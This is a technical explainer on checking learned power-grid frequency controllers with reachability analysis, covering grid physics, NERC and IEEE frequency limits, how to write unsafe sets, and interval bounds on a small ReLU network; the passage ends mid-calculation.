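# Checking that a learned controller keeps power-grid frequency between 58 and 62 Hz

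## Grid frequency and the learned controllers that act on it

Engineers can use reachability analysis to check a neural network that has learned to raise and lower power before they connect it to a grid. They compute every command the network could give for a stated range of measurements, run those commands through a mathematical model of the grid, and test whether the frequency could leave a permitted band. The band here is 58 to 62 Hz, which Suman Maiti and Soumyajit Dey used in a 2024 study of a learned agent defending a 60 Hz grid. Much of the difficulty comes from how fast frequency can change, which depends on the machines connected to the grid.

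### Power balance and inertia

Alternating current repeatedly reverses direction, and grid frequency is the number of full cycles it completes per second, nominally 60 Hz in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. Conventional generators set this frequency by how fast they rotate. All the generators on one grid turn in step. *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a reference document from NERC, which oversees reliability on the North American grid, treats the whole system as one large machine whose speed is the frequency. The machine speeds up when power stations feed in more power than customers draw and slows down when they feed in less.

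The one-machine picture works well over minutes but less well over seconds. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a recording from a European outage in December 2004 in which the frequencies in Switzerland and Greece swung out of step. A controller that reads its local frequency may therefore briefly measure a frequency different from the grid average.

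When a power station fails, grid frequency falls gradually because the remaining machines store energy in their rotation, which engineers call inertia. Denholm, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Inertia and the Power Grid*, work through an example in which 30 generators of 1,000 MW each supply 30,000 MW of demand and one of them fails. Demand stays at 30,000 MW, so the missing 1,000 MW comes from the rotation of the other 29 machines, about 34 MW from each. If each machine stores 4 gigawatt-seconds of energy, enough to deliver its rated power for four seconds, it loses a little under 1% of that energy in the first second and frequency falls to about 59.7 Hz. With no other response, frequency reaches 59.5 Hz after about two seconds, the level at which relays in most of the United States start cutting off customers.

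The size of the loss matters a great deal. A loss of 2,000 MW on the same grid shortens the time to about one second, and a loss of 500 MW stretches it to more than six. (Those two figures allow for the fact that many motors draw less power as they slow down, which helps a little.)

Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through inverters, electronic converters that produce alternating current without any rotating mass tied to the grid's frequency. If inverters replaced half the spinning machines in the example, the stored energy would halve and frequency would fall twice as fast, reaching 59.5 Hz in about one second. But Denholm and colleagues stress that inverters can also respond many times faster than a steam valve, so a grid that uses them well needs less inertia. They thought serious trouble from falling inertia was unlikely in the two large US grids during the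 decade after 2020, and Texas had already run with wind supplying 58% of its power at one moment in 2019. Grids with less inertia still need protection against frequency drops, and more of that protection now comes from control rules that someone must write or train.

### The layers of frequency control

The first response after inertia comes from governors, which are speed controllers on individual generators. When frequency drops, a governor opens a valve to let in more steam or water. With a typical setting, known as 5% droop, it calls for the generator's full output at a frequency error of 5% (3 Hz) and proportionally less at smaller errors. Valves take time to move, and a generator already at full output cannot add more. NERC plots an event on the western US grid in which frequency reached its lowest point about ten seconds after a large generator tripped. Governors stop the fall and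 hold frequency steady below 60 Hz, but they do not return it to 60 Hz.

Automatic generation control (AGC) does that over the following minutes. It is software in a regional control centre that sends new power targets, called set points, to selected generators. It works from a quantity called area control error, in megawatts. Leaving out small corrections for metering and clock errors, the formula is:

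ACE = (actual outflow − scheduled outflow) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Here B is the region's obligation to support frequency, a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 Hz. For example, a region with B = −50 has bought 300 MW from its neighbours, but its meters show 310 MW flowing in, and frequency is 60.01 Hz. Its error is −10 + 5 = −5 MW, so its generators should produce 5 MW more, even though frequency is slightly high. The formula's measurements typically arrive every two to six seconds, so AGC plays no part in the first two seconds after a failure.

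Protection relays act independently of the governors and AGC. When frequency falls below an under-frequency relay's fixed threshold, the relay disconnects a block of customers, sometimes within a fraction of a second. Operators treat this, called load shedding, as a last resort. Other relays disconnect generators when frequency rises too high.

None of these layers guarantees anything about the path that frequency takes. Governors and AGC aim for a steady value, but as *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (2026) points out, reaching that value does not by itself keep frequency within set limits along the way. Frequency can dip below a relay threshold before settling at 60 Hz.

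### Learned controllers and where they act

Governors respond linearly to frequency, so twice the error produces twice the extra power. Inverters could follow almost any curve, but Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, observed that they still used linear rules, largely because nonlinear ones are hard to design. Engineers could instead have a computer solve an optimisation problem at every moment, with the frequency limits as constraints. But the computation takes time, and according to Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, this approach is generally used in the slower, AGC-like layer. A neural network shifts the heavy computation to training. Once trained, it turns measurements into a command almost instantly,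 and its response can be as nonlinear as training makes it.

The fastest learned controllers run in the inverters, where they read frequency and a few related quantities and command extra power within the first seconds of a disturbance. Kamal and colleagues built one for wind turbines in a microgrid, a small grid that can run on its own. The inputs in their model are the speed, mechanical power and valve position of a diesel generator and the rotor speed of the turbine. The output is a signal that makes the turbine briefly feed in more power, which slows its rotor. To train the network, they solved an optimal-control problem offline for many sample disturbances and had it imitate the solutions. They then tested it in a detailed simulation of a 33-node diesel and wind grid. In the abstract, they claim that frequency deviations always stay within the safety bounds, but in their list of contributions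 they claim only that deviations stay "close to" the limits, which may not be enough to avoid tripping a relay with a fixed threshold.

Other designs work less directly. In *Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2025), a network adjusts how strongly an inverter imitates the inertia, damping and droop of a spinning generator. Frequency stayed within 0.02 Hz of its target in various test scenarios on a simplified model. The network also keeps training while it runs, which would make it hard to check beforehand, since a check covers one fixed set of weights and further training changes them.

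There are also learned controllers for AGC, which read regional quantities such as area control error and command generator set points. *Safe dynamic optimization of automatic generation control via imitation-based reinforcement learning* reports a numerical study of one on the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard test model with ten generators based on the New England grid. *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (2026) uses the same test grid and trains a neural network with 20 internal units on random step changes in power at every node. Neural networks of that size are small by the standards of modern AI, which makes it easier to compute the full range of their possible behavior.

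After a severe fault, emergency agents read frequency, voltage and power flows over a wide area and decide which customers or generators to disconnect. Their commands are discrete, since a circuit is either on or off, and a wrong one can black out a district unnecessarily. Because they use data from a wider area than fixed relays do, they might disconnect fewer customers or choose them better. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid*, Jin (2025) lists emergency control among the uses of learned agents and warns that violating limits can damage equipment and cause blackouts.

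### How far they have left simulation

All the results above for frequency controllers come from simulation. Learned agents have reached control rooms, but for slower work. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (2020) describes a prototype in the control centre of the Jiangsu utility in China that regulated voltage and transmission losses. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes one on a server in a provincial control centre, which works on voltage and line flows and receives a snapshot of the live grid every five minutes. A power-flow calculation tests this agent's proposed actions before anyone implements them. Five minutes is ample time for this check, but a frequency controller may have only one second.

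A learned controller can also perform worse on hardware than in simulation. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) gives a rare comparison of the two, from an industrial energy plant and not a grid. In 90 simulated days, the learned controller ran the plant at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.8 for a conventional set of rules. In three days on the real plant, it cost 8.6 cents against 8.3. It also did worse on supply security, scoring 3.5 kelvins against 1.1 on a measure where lower is better. Three days is a short trial, and the cost difference could be noise. Still, the controller's advantage did not carry over to the real plant, even though the simulation model had been calibrated. A formal check also depends on a model, so its result may not carry over either.

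Researchers working on other grid tasks describe similar obstacles. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, cites strict safety requirements, brittleness under rare disturbances and poor performance on unfamiliar grid layouts. *RL2Grid* (2025), which presents benchmark tasks designed with grid operators, reports that existing methods struggle with complex dynamics and hard physical limits. Utilities mostly use AI for jobs such as forecasting demand and deciding which equipment to maintain first. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that outputs that are uneven or impossible to audit hold back wider use.

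### What is inside the network, and what testing leaves open

The networks that this kind of check handles best are feedforward ReLU networks. "Feedforward" means that numbers pass from input to output without looping back. Each layer forms several weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The next layer does the same with the results, and the last layer is usually a plain weighted sum. A very small network for a battery shows the idea. Let x be the frequency minus 60 Hz, and let u be the power the battery feeds in, in per unit (p.u.), meaning as a fraction of the system's rated power:

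h₁ = ReLU(−x)

h₂ = ReLU(−x − 1)

u = 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂

At 59.5 Hz, x is −0.5, so h₁ is 0.5, h₂ is 0, and the battery supplies 0.05 p.u. At 58.5 Hz, h₁ is 1.5, h₂ is 0.5, and the battery supplies 0.1 p.u. As frequency falls from 60 to 59 Hz, the battery's output rises in a straight line to 0.1 p.u., then stays there at lower frequencies, as if the battery had hit its limit. Above 60 Hz, the battery supplies nothing. The output of every ReLU network consists of straight pieces like these, joined at the points where some ReLU switches on or off. A large network has many more pieces, in more dimensions.

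A person could choose the weights by hand in the battery example, but in reinforcement learning an algorithm chooses them. The network acts on a simulated grid, the simulator returns a score called a reward after each step, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the expected total reward. Designers usually express safety limits through the reward. For an agent that adjusts generator output, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, by Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, combines a constant reward for every step the grid stays up (with a coefficient of 1), a term for overloaded lines (0.5) and a term for cost (0.5). Penalizing violations lowers the reward, so the network learns to have fewer of them, but nothing forces the number to zero. Tabas and Zhang made this criticism of most learned frequency controllers. Some methods explicitly limit violations during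 training, but in one common form, which Jin describes, the limit applies to the long-run average and allows occasional violations.

Developers then test the finished network on simulated faults. This catches many problems but cannot cover every case, because frequency, power and the size of a disturbance all vary continuously. Even coarse sampling produces too many cases to test. Four measurements at 100 values each give 100 million starting states, and if a disturbance can take ten values at each of ten time steps, each of those states has ten billion possible futures. Safe behaviour in the tested cases doesn't guarantee safe behaviour in neighbouring ones, since Marzari and colleagues note that small changes in the input can push a trained network into an unsafe action. If a formal check returns "safe", no starting state in the stated set and no disturbance within the stated bounds can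 take the modelled frequency outside the band during the period checked.

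## Writing the frequency limit as a set of unsafe states

A reachability check needs an exact statement of what must never happen. Grid engineers have many frequency limits, and most pair a frequency with a time. For example, a generator in Texas has to stay connected for nine minutes at 60.6 Hz but may disconnect immediately at 61.8 Hz. The 58 to 62 Hz band doesn't include times, so how useful it is depends on where 58 and 62 Hz fall among the limits already in use.

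### The limits that relays and standards use

Load shedding usually comes first when frequency falls. In *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) simulated how grid protection copes with sudden changes in demand, using three load-shedding stages meant to reflect practice in Texas. Relays disconnect 5% of demand at 59.3 Hz, another 10% at 58.9 Hz and another 10% at 58.3 Hz. The stages have no deliberate delay, but the simulations allow 0.02 seconds for a relay to operate. Stages vary by region, and Denholm and colleagues put the first one at 59.5 Hz for most of the United States. NERC's load-shedding standard, PRC-006, requires simulated frequency to stay above a curve that starts at 58.0 Hz and below another that starts at 61.8 Hz when a region is short of generation by up to 25% of its demand.

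NERC's *PRC-024-4* defines a "no trip zone", a set of frequencies and durations within which a generator's frequency relay must leave it connected. The standard covers synchronous generators, whose rotors turn in step with the grid, and two older types of wind turbine. Outside the zone a generator may disconnect but does not have to, and its owner need not install a frequency relay. Owners may also set a relay to trip inside the zone if they document an equipment limit that requires it. Most generators could therefore leave the grid only once the frequency and its duration fall outside the zone, but a few could leave sooner.

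Larger solar, battery and wind plants that connect through inverters come under a separate standard, NERC's *PRC-029-1*. It requires them to ride through a disturbance, staying connected as long as frequency and voltage remain within a stated zone. NERC's *PRC-029-1 Technical Rationale* (2024) traces the standard partly to several recent events in which inverter plants failed to do this, and aligns its frequency requirements with IEEE 2800, an engineering standard for inverter plants on the transmission network. FERC, the US energy regulator, approved both standards in *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025), and Ianni's *Protection System Settings* gives 1 October 2026 as the date they take effect.

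Rooftop solar and other small sources on distribution networks follow IEEE 1547. Unlike the no trip zone, its settings give the time by which a source must disconnect. The table shows the default settings from the 2018 edition next to the load-shedding stages and the generator limits.

| Limit | Low frequency | High frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Load shedding, Texas (as of 2019) | 59.3 Hz (5% of demand), 58.9 Hz (15%), 58.3 Hz (25%), no deliberate delay | none |
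| Earliest generator trip, Texas | 59.4 Hz (9 min), 58.4 Hz (30 s), 58.0 Hz (2 s), 57.5 Hz (at once) | 60.6 Hz (9 min), 61.6 Hz (30 s), 61.8 Hz (at once) |
| Earliest generator trip, eastern grid | 59.5 Hz (30 min), 59.0 Hz (4 min), 58.5 Hz (33 s), 58.0 Hz (4.4 s), 57.8 Hz (at once) | 60.5 Hz (10 min), 61.0 Hz (112 s), 61.5 Hz (21 s), 61.8 Hz (at once) |
| Earliest generator trip, western grid | 59.4 Hz (3 min), 58.4 Hz (30 s), 57.8 Hz (7.5 s), 57.3 Hz (0.75 s), 57.0 Hz (at once) | 60.6 Hz (3 min), 61.6 Hz (30 s), 61.7 Hz (at once) |
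| Earliest generator trip, Quebec | 59.4 Hz (11 min), 58.5 Hz (90 s), 57.5 Hz (10 s), 57.0 Hz (2 s), 56.5 Hz (0.35 s), below 55.5 Hz (at once) | 60.6 Hz (11 min), 61.5 Hz (90 s), 63.0 Hz (5 s), above 66.0 Hz (at once) |
| Required trip, small sources (IEEE 1547 defaults) | 58.5 Hz (300 s), 56.5 Hz (0.16 s) | 61.2 Hz (300 s), 62.0 Hz (0.16 s) |

The eastern figures are points on two curves. For a frequency f, the minimum time in seconds is:

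10^(1.7373f − 100.116) at 59.5 Hz and below, down to 57.8 Hz

10^(90.935 − 1.45713f) at 60.5 Hz and above, up to 61.8 Hz

NERC wants relays to calculate frequency over a window of time, typically 50 to 100 milliseconds, so even an "immediate" trip involves a short delay. It does not permit an instantaneous trip on an instantaneous reading.

### Why abnormal frequency does damage

Engineers usually worry most about the long blades at the low-pressure end of a steam turbine. Every blade has natural frequencies at which it vibrates easily, and the steam pushes on it in a pattern that repeats with each turn of the shaft. Designers keep the natural frequencies away from multiples of the normal running speed. When grid frequency changes, the shaft speed and its multiples change too, and one of them can match a natural frequency. The blades then shake hard enough to start or lengthen small cracks.

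Metal does not recover from this between events, so a minute of running at 58.5 Hz adds to every earlier minute. PRC-024-4 reflects this by requiring an owner to report a new equipment limit when a turbine has used up its lifetime allowance for abnormal frequency. The accumulation also explains why the permitted times in the table shrink so quickly as frequency moves away from 60 Hz.

Transformers and generators have a different problem, called overfluxing. The magnetic flux in an iron core is proportional to voltage divided by frequency. At 58 Hz and normal voltage, flux is 60/58 of its usual value, or 3.4% too high. If voltage is also 5% high, flux is 8.6% too high. Once the iron saturates, flux spreads into bolts, clamps and tank walls that weren't designed to carry it, and they heat up. Many machines therefore have a relay that measures volts per hertz. NERC's standard covers these relays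 as well as the frequency relays.

A limit on frequency alone can't rule out overfluxing. A transformer at 59 Hz and 110% voltage has about 12% too much flux, which is more than it would have at 58 Hz and normal voltage. To prevent this, a designer can add a limit on the ratio of voltage to frequency. This is no harder to check than a limit on frequency, because "voltage greater than a constant times frequency" is a linear condition.

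### Where 58 and 62 Hz come from

At 58.0 Hz, NERC's boundaries let a generator trip after 2 seconds in Texas, about 4.4 seconds on the eastern grid, 30 seconds on the western grid and 90 seconds in Quebec. At 62.0 Hz, generators may trip immediately everywhere except Quebec, where they must stay connected for 90 seconds. The upper limit is therefore more severe than the lower one on three of the four grids, although 58.0 Hz is already close to the point where generators start to disconnect in Texas and the east.

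*Smart Grid Security* (Maiti and Dey, 2024) describes 58 to 62 Hz as the safe zone for equipment and says that customers' equipment is damaged outside it. It cites two computer-security papers for this, from 2018 and 2019. The first, *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018), simulates sudden demand changes on a small test grid. Its safe interval is 58.2 to 61.2 Hz, which it describes as common in North America. These limits are settings for relays that disconnect generators, and the harm the paper describes is to generators rather than to customers' equipment. *BlackIoT* also quotes European guidance that a blackout is hard to avoid below 47.5 Hz or above 51.5 Hz on a 50 Hz grid. Scaled to 60 Hz, those limits would be 57.0 and 61.8 Hz.

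In the 2019 paper, by Huang and colleagues, generator relays trip after 2 seconds at 58.0 Hz and immediately at 61.8 Hz. The stated purpose is again to prevent permanent damage to generators. They also mention that Texas rules allow extra under-frequency relays on transmission equipment if the relays are set at 58.0 Hz or below. They give no 62 Hz limit for customers' equipment.

The cited papers reasonably support a lower limit near 58 Hz if the concern is generators. They do not support the 62 Hz limit or the claim about customers. That claim would need its own evidence, because many electronic power supplies run on both 50 and 60 Hz grids, and an ordinary motor turns only about 3% slower at 58 Hz. IEEE 1547 does use 62.0 Hz as the default at which small sources must disconnect within 0.16 seconds, but Maiti and Dey do not cite it.

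Maiti and Dey's unsafe set is also inconsistent with the relay settings in their own study. They use the same settings as Huang and colleagues, and their table shows all generation tripping without delay at 61.8 Hz. The upper part of the unsafe set begins at 62 Hz, so the conventional relays would already have shut down every generator in the model before the frequency reached it.

Maiti and Dey use a second, tighter band, 59.5 to 60.5 Hz, for normal operation. This band has firmer backing because it matches the range in which NERC requires generators on the eastern grid to run continuously, and the ranges for the other three grids are only 0.1 Hz wider on each side. Maiti and Dey trained their agent to stay inside the tighter band but used the wider one for the formal check because the tighter one could produce counterexamples.

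### From a band to a set

Suppose for now that the grid model has a single frequency, f. The unsafe set is

U = {f < 58} ∪ {f > 62}

where the symbol ∪ joins the two parts, so a state belongs to U if it belongs to either. Other quantities in the state, such as valve positions, don't appear in the definition. A state with f = 57.9 is in U whatever the valves are doing. For the small battery network in the previous section, where x is frequency minus 60, the same set is {x < −2} ∪ {x > 2}.

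Each part is a half-space, the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary. A half-space is convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The union of the two parts is not convex, since 57 Hz and 63 Hz are both unsafe but the point halfway between them, 60 Hz, is safe. The usual tools for testing overlap rely on convex sets, so a checker handles the two parts one at a time. It finds the lowest frequency the grid can reach and compares it with 58 Hz, then finds the highest and compares it with 62 Hz.

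Separate tests also show the designer which limit is violated. The battery in the example does nothing above 60 Hz, so if no other equipment responds, a lasting surplus of power will push frequency above 62 Hz, however well the battery handles shortages.

As written, U excludes 58.0 Hz, but the two-second limit in Texas applies at 58.0 Hz and below. To match that limit, the designer has to write f ≤ 58. U is a set of grid states, but a controller normally outputs something else, such as the battery's 0.1 p.u. of power. A model of the grid has to convert that power into frequency before anyone can compare it with U.

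Safety also needs a time span. Let R(t) be the set of all states the grid can be in at time t, starting anywhere in the stated set of starting states and facing any disturbance within the stated bounds. The controller is safe up to time T if

R(t) ∩ U = ∅ for every t from 0 to T

or in words, if no reachable state lies in the unsafe set at any moment of the period. "Every t" includes the moments between a controller's measurements. Suppose that a checker computes states every 0.1 seconds, and that frequency can change by at most 1 Hz per second. Frequency could be 58.02 Hz at two neighbouring steps and still dip to 57.97 Hz halfway between them. The checker can deal with this by computing the states for the whole interval or by moving the limit inwards by 0.05 Hz, to 58.05 Hz.

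### Each generator's frequency or the average

Real grids have no single frequency f. If three generators of equal size briefly run at 57.6, 59.4 and 59.7 Hz, their average is 58.9 Hz, which is inside the band. But the first generator is in the unsafe range and, under the Texas settings, would trip if it stayed there for two seconds. The average becomes less informative as the generators differ more in size. If a machine with 5% of the grid's inertia drops to 57 Hz while the rest stay at 59.5 Hz, the inertia-weighted average is still almost 59.4 Hz.

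Huang and colleagues saw this kind of separation in a model of a real North American grid with more than 5,000 nodes. After a sudden 30% rise in demand, the frequency at one group of nodes fell below all three load-shedding thresholds in about six seconds of simulated time. Another group never reached the first threshold, and its frequency began to rise once the relays had cut demand elsewhere. By the end of the run, the gap between the groups had stopped growing but had not closed, so an average over all the nodes would not have described either group.

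When demand fell by 30% instead, only a few nodes passed 61.8 Hz in the first five seconds. That was enough for relays to disconnect a quarter of the generation, because each relay measures the frequency at its own node.

To protect every generator, the designer writes one pair of half-spaces for each. With n generators,

U = {f₁ < 58} ∪ {f₁ > 62} ∪ … ∪ {fₙ < 58} ∪ {fₙ > 62}

The ten-generator New England test grid needs 20 tests at each time step instead of two. The tests take little computation; most of it goes into the grid model, which has to track ten frequencies and the swings between them. A one-machine model can't express this property, one reason Huang and colleagues give for rejecting such models after large disturbances. Maiti and Dey write U with a single f. They penalize each generator's deviation during training, but plot only averages over all generators.

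A designer who knows only the average frequency can sometimes still bound each generator's frequency. If a separate analysis shows that no generator differs from the average by more than 0.5 Hz, then keeping the average between 58.5 and 61.5 Hz keeps every generator between 58 and 62 Hz. In the three-generator example, the largest difference from the average is 1.3 Hz, so the average would have to stay within the narrower range of 59.3 to 60.7 Hz.

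### A fixed period or all time

The result can depend on the choice of T. For example, the grid might suddenly and permanently lose 0.12 p.u. of generation, with nothing but the battery responding. In Denholm and colleagues' example, losing a thirtieth of the supply lowers frequency by about a quarter of a hertz per second. With the same inertia, a shortfall of 1 p.u. would lower it proportionally, by 7.5 Hz per second. The battery reaches its ceiling of 0.1 p.u. at 59 Hz, about 2.4 seconds after the loss. The grid is then still short by 0.02 p.u., so frequency keeps falling by 0.15 Hz per second and passes 58 Hz about 9 seconds after the loss. A check with T = 5 seconds returns safe, although frequency is at 58.6 Hz and falling, while a check with T = 10 seconds returns unsafe.

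The period should therefore cover at least the lowest point of the dip, which came after about ten seconds in NERC's western event, and preferably some of the recovery. But a long period is harder to check, because a checker usually computes an over-approximation (a set guaranteed to contain every reachable state, plus some the grid can't reach), and the unreachable part of that set tends to grow with each step.

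A designer can sometimes show that the grid never enters U without computing any of those steps. This requires finding an invariant set, which is a set of states that the grid can't leave once inside. The set must contain all the starting states and not overlap U. For the battery and any shortfall between 0 and 0.08 p.u., the range from 59.2 to 60 Hz is an invariant set. At 59.2 Hz the battery supplies 0.08 p.u., which covers the largest shortfall, so frequency can't fall any further. At 60 Hz the battery supplies nothing, so nothing pushes frequency up. A grid that starts in this range therefore stays there, even if the shortfall keeps changing.

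Another approach is to compute the reachable states up to time T and show that those at T all lie inside the starting set. The same argument then applies to every later period. The whole state has to return to that set, including valve positions and generator powers, and the check has to allow for new disturbances in each period.

Both methods can prove claims that are false of the real grid if the model omits a relevant variable. The battery model above doesn't track stored energy, so the modeled battery can supply 0.08 p.u. indefinitely. A real battery runs out, perhaps within an hour, and frequency then starts to fall again. The designer would have to add the battery's charge to the state to prove a claim about all time, but omitting it does little harm if the claim covers only the first 30 seconds.

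### Limits on how fast frequency changes

Some equipment reacts to how fast the frequency changes. A very fast change can mean that part of the network has separated from the rest, and some relays disconnect small generators when they detect one. IEEE 1547 requires small sources to ride through average rates of change of up to 0.5, 2 or 3 Hz per second, depending on their category.

The band on f misses this completely. In the battery example, at the moment the grid loses 0.12 p.u., frequency is still exactly 60 Hz and already falling by 0.9 Hz per second. To catch it, the designer uses the fact that in a simple grid model the rate of change is proportional to the power imbalance. With d for the shortfall and u for the battery's power,

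rate of change of f = 7.5 × (u − d)

A limit of 0.5 Hz per second then means that u and d may differ by at most 0.067 p.u., which again gives two half-spaces. This limit involves the disturbance d, so d must be part of the state for U to be a set of states.

Relays, however, compare frequencies over a short window instead of measuring an instantaneous rate, so a sharp jump that lasts 20 milliseconds may not register. To model this, the designer adds the frequency from 0.1 seconds ago as another state and limits the difference between it and the current frequency. That avoids false alarms from very short spikes, but every extra state makes the reachable set harder to compute.

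### Limits that allow a certain time

Most rows in the table above have the form "not below this frequency for longer than this time". No set of frequencies can express that. A grid at 57.9 Hz that crossed the threshold a moment ago is within the Texas limit, and a grid at 57.9 Hz that has been there for three seconds is not, although the frequency is the same. The state has to carry some memory, and the simplest form is a timer, τ:

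τ grows by 1 each second while f ≤ 58.0

τ returns to 0 when f > 58.0

U = {τ ≥ 2}

The unsafe set is now a half-space in τ, which is as easy to test as before. The dynamics are more complicated, because the timer follows one rule below the threshold and another above it. When the reachable set lies across 58.0 Hz, the checker has to split it and follow both parts. The Texas table needs five such timers, for 59.4, 58.4, 58.0, 60.6 and 61.6 Hz, plus two ordinary half-spaces for the limits without a delay. A grid with ten generators would therefore need 50 timers. The eastern curves have no steps, so a designer would replace each curve with a staircase on its strict side and use one timer per step.

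In one simulation by Huang and colleagues, frequency rose after a large drop in demand and settled at about 61.7 Hz. They correctly note that this does not trip generators immediately, since the instantaneous limit is 61.8 Hz. But their settings also trip any generator that spends 30 seconds at 61.6 Hz or above, so generators would start to disconnect after half a minute if frequency stayed where it had settled. A check against only 61.8 Hz or 62 Hz would label this path safe, so the check must also track how long frequency stays at or above 61.6 Hz.

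A test that takes less computation sometimes makes a timer unnecessary. Suppose the reachable set first touches 58.0 Hz at 3.1 seconds and lies entirely above it from 4.6 seconds onwards. Then no path can have spent more than 1.5 seconds below the threshold, so the two-second limit holds. If the set instead touches 58.0 Hz for a total of three seconds, the limit may still hold, because one path may be below the threshold at the beginning and a different one at the end, with neither staying there for two seconds. The checker would need the timer to settle that case.

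Tracking blade fatigue requires a timer that never resets, because the lifetime allowance covers every event since the turbine entered service. A check that covers ten seconds can put an upper limit on how much of that allowance one disturbance uses, but it can't show that the turbine will stay within its allowance for 30 years. The plant's owner can add the upper limit for each disturbance to the record.

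### Bands that are too wide or too narrow

With a 58 to 62 Hz band, a controller can pass even though a quarter of customers lose power. All three Texas load-shedding stages lie above 58 Hz, so frequency can fall to 58.2 Hz, trigger them all and recover without entering U. That may well be a good result for an emergency agent, but if the controller is supposed to prevent load shedding in Texas, the lower limit should be 59.3 Hz.

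A wide band also requires a more detailed grid model. On the real grid, relays disconnect customers below 59.3 Hz, and generators may disconnect above 61.8 Hz. If the model leaves these out, its predictions below 59.3 Hz no longer match the real grid. They can make the controller look less safe than it is, because load shedding normally helps frequency recover, or safer than it is, because shedding too much can push frequency up towards the generators' high limits. So the designer has to either model the relays or move the limit back to the first relay threshold.

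If the band is too narrow, failing the check is weak evidence of a bad controller. Denholm and colleagues' example grid reached 59.5 Hz in two seconds, so a slow controller would fail with that limit however well it handled the next minute. Any controller with limited power would also fail if the loss of generation were large enough. Yet the generators may not be at risk, since NERC's curve for the eastern grid keeps them connected for about half an hour at 59.5 Hz. A narrow band also leaves less room for the over-approximation, so the check is more often inconclusive for a safe controller.

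Running the check against several limits and recording the largest disturbance each one tolerates is therefore more informative. For the battery, with a permanent shortfall and no time limit, frequency stays at or above 59.5 Hz for shortfalls up to 0.05 p.u., and at or above 59.3 Hz for shortfalls up to 0.07 p.u. For limits of 59 Hz and 58 Hz, the largest tolerated shortfall is the same, 0.1 p.u., because beyond that the battery can supply no more power and frequency falls below both. For these larger shortfalls, lowering the limit from 59 to 58 Hz only delays the violation by a few seconds.

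## Computing everything the network can output

A controller affects the grid only through its commands, so the checker first works out which commands the network could give. For this it needs the trained weights, which are fixed, and a set of possible measurements that an engineer has to choose.

The example in this section is a battery controller with two ReLUs. As before, x is the frequency minus 60 Hz and u is the power command in p.u.

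p₁ = −x − 0.5, h₁ = ReLU(p₁)

p₂ = −x − 1.5, h₂ = ReLU(p₂)

u = 0.2h₁ − 0.2h₂

This battery does nothing above 59.5 Hz. As frequency falls from 59.5 to 58.5 Hz, its command rises linearly from 0 to 0.2 p.u., and it stays at 0.2 p.u. below 58.5 Hz. The network is small enough that the right answer is obvious, so each method's error is easy to see.

### Choosing the input set

The input set needs a range for each of the network's inputs. The example network takes only frequency, but Kamal and colleagues' wind-turbine controller takes four quantities and so needs four ranges. Many networks take rescaled measurements, such as the frequency deviation divided by 2. The engineer has to rescale the ranges in the same way, or the check will cover the wrong inputs.

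The ranges should include every condition in which the controller is expected to act. For a 58 to 62 Hz band, the range for x should include at least −2 to 2. The example uses only −2 to 0, which covers shortages of power but not surpluses.

Measurements also contain errors. If the meter can be wrong by 0.02 Hz either way, a grid between 58 and 60 Hz can produce readings from 57.98 to 60.02 Hz. Delay can cause a larger error. When frequency falls by 0.9 Hz per second, a reading that is 0.1 seconds old is 0.09 Hz too high. On its steepest part, the example network changes its command by 0.2 p.u. per hertz, so this delay reduces the commanded power by 0.018 p.u.

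Su and Zhao (2024), in *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control*, add forecast errors and false data from cyberattacks to the list. An attacker can change a reading by more than the meter's normal error, so for attacks the range has to include any value that would pass the utility's bad-data checks.

The simplest input set is a box, in which each measurement varies independently within its range. Boxes usually contain combinations that can't occur. Suppose a network reads the frequency at two neighbouring nodes, each between 58 and 60 Hz. If the two never differ by more than 0.1 Hz, only about a tenth of the box is possible, and the engineer can exclude the rest with two linear conditions. Excluding it makes the check easier, but the 0.1 Hz limit has to hold during the disturbances that matter. Frequencies at different nodes can diverge after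 a large fault, as they did in Huang and colleagues' simulations.

If the input set is too small, the check can succeed without covering the cases that matter. For x between −0.4 and 0, the example network's command is always zero. A checker would prove this immediately, but the proof doesn't cover what the battery does at 59 Hz. Networks are also least predictable outside their training data, where a ReLU network's output eventually follows a straight line and may command far too much power. If the set is too large, the check takes longer and may report violations that could never happen.

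Much of the published evidence on checking networks comes from small input sets. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) includes a benchmark called cersyve, whose input sets cover a control system's entire bounded state space. Its designers point out that most other benchmarks cover only a small region around a data point or part of the state space. Checking a grid controller requires input sets closer to cersyve's, because a severe fault can move the frequency across most of the permitted band.

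### Interval arithmetic

The quickest method tracks only the smallest and largest value of each number in the network. For x between −2 and 0, p₁ lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and p₂ between −1.5 and 0.5. The ReLUs turn the negative parts into zero, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1.5 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5. The smallest possible u then combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, and the largest u does the reverse:

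smallest u = 0.2 × 0 − 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1

largest u = 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 0 = 0.3

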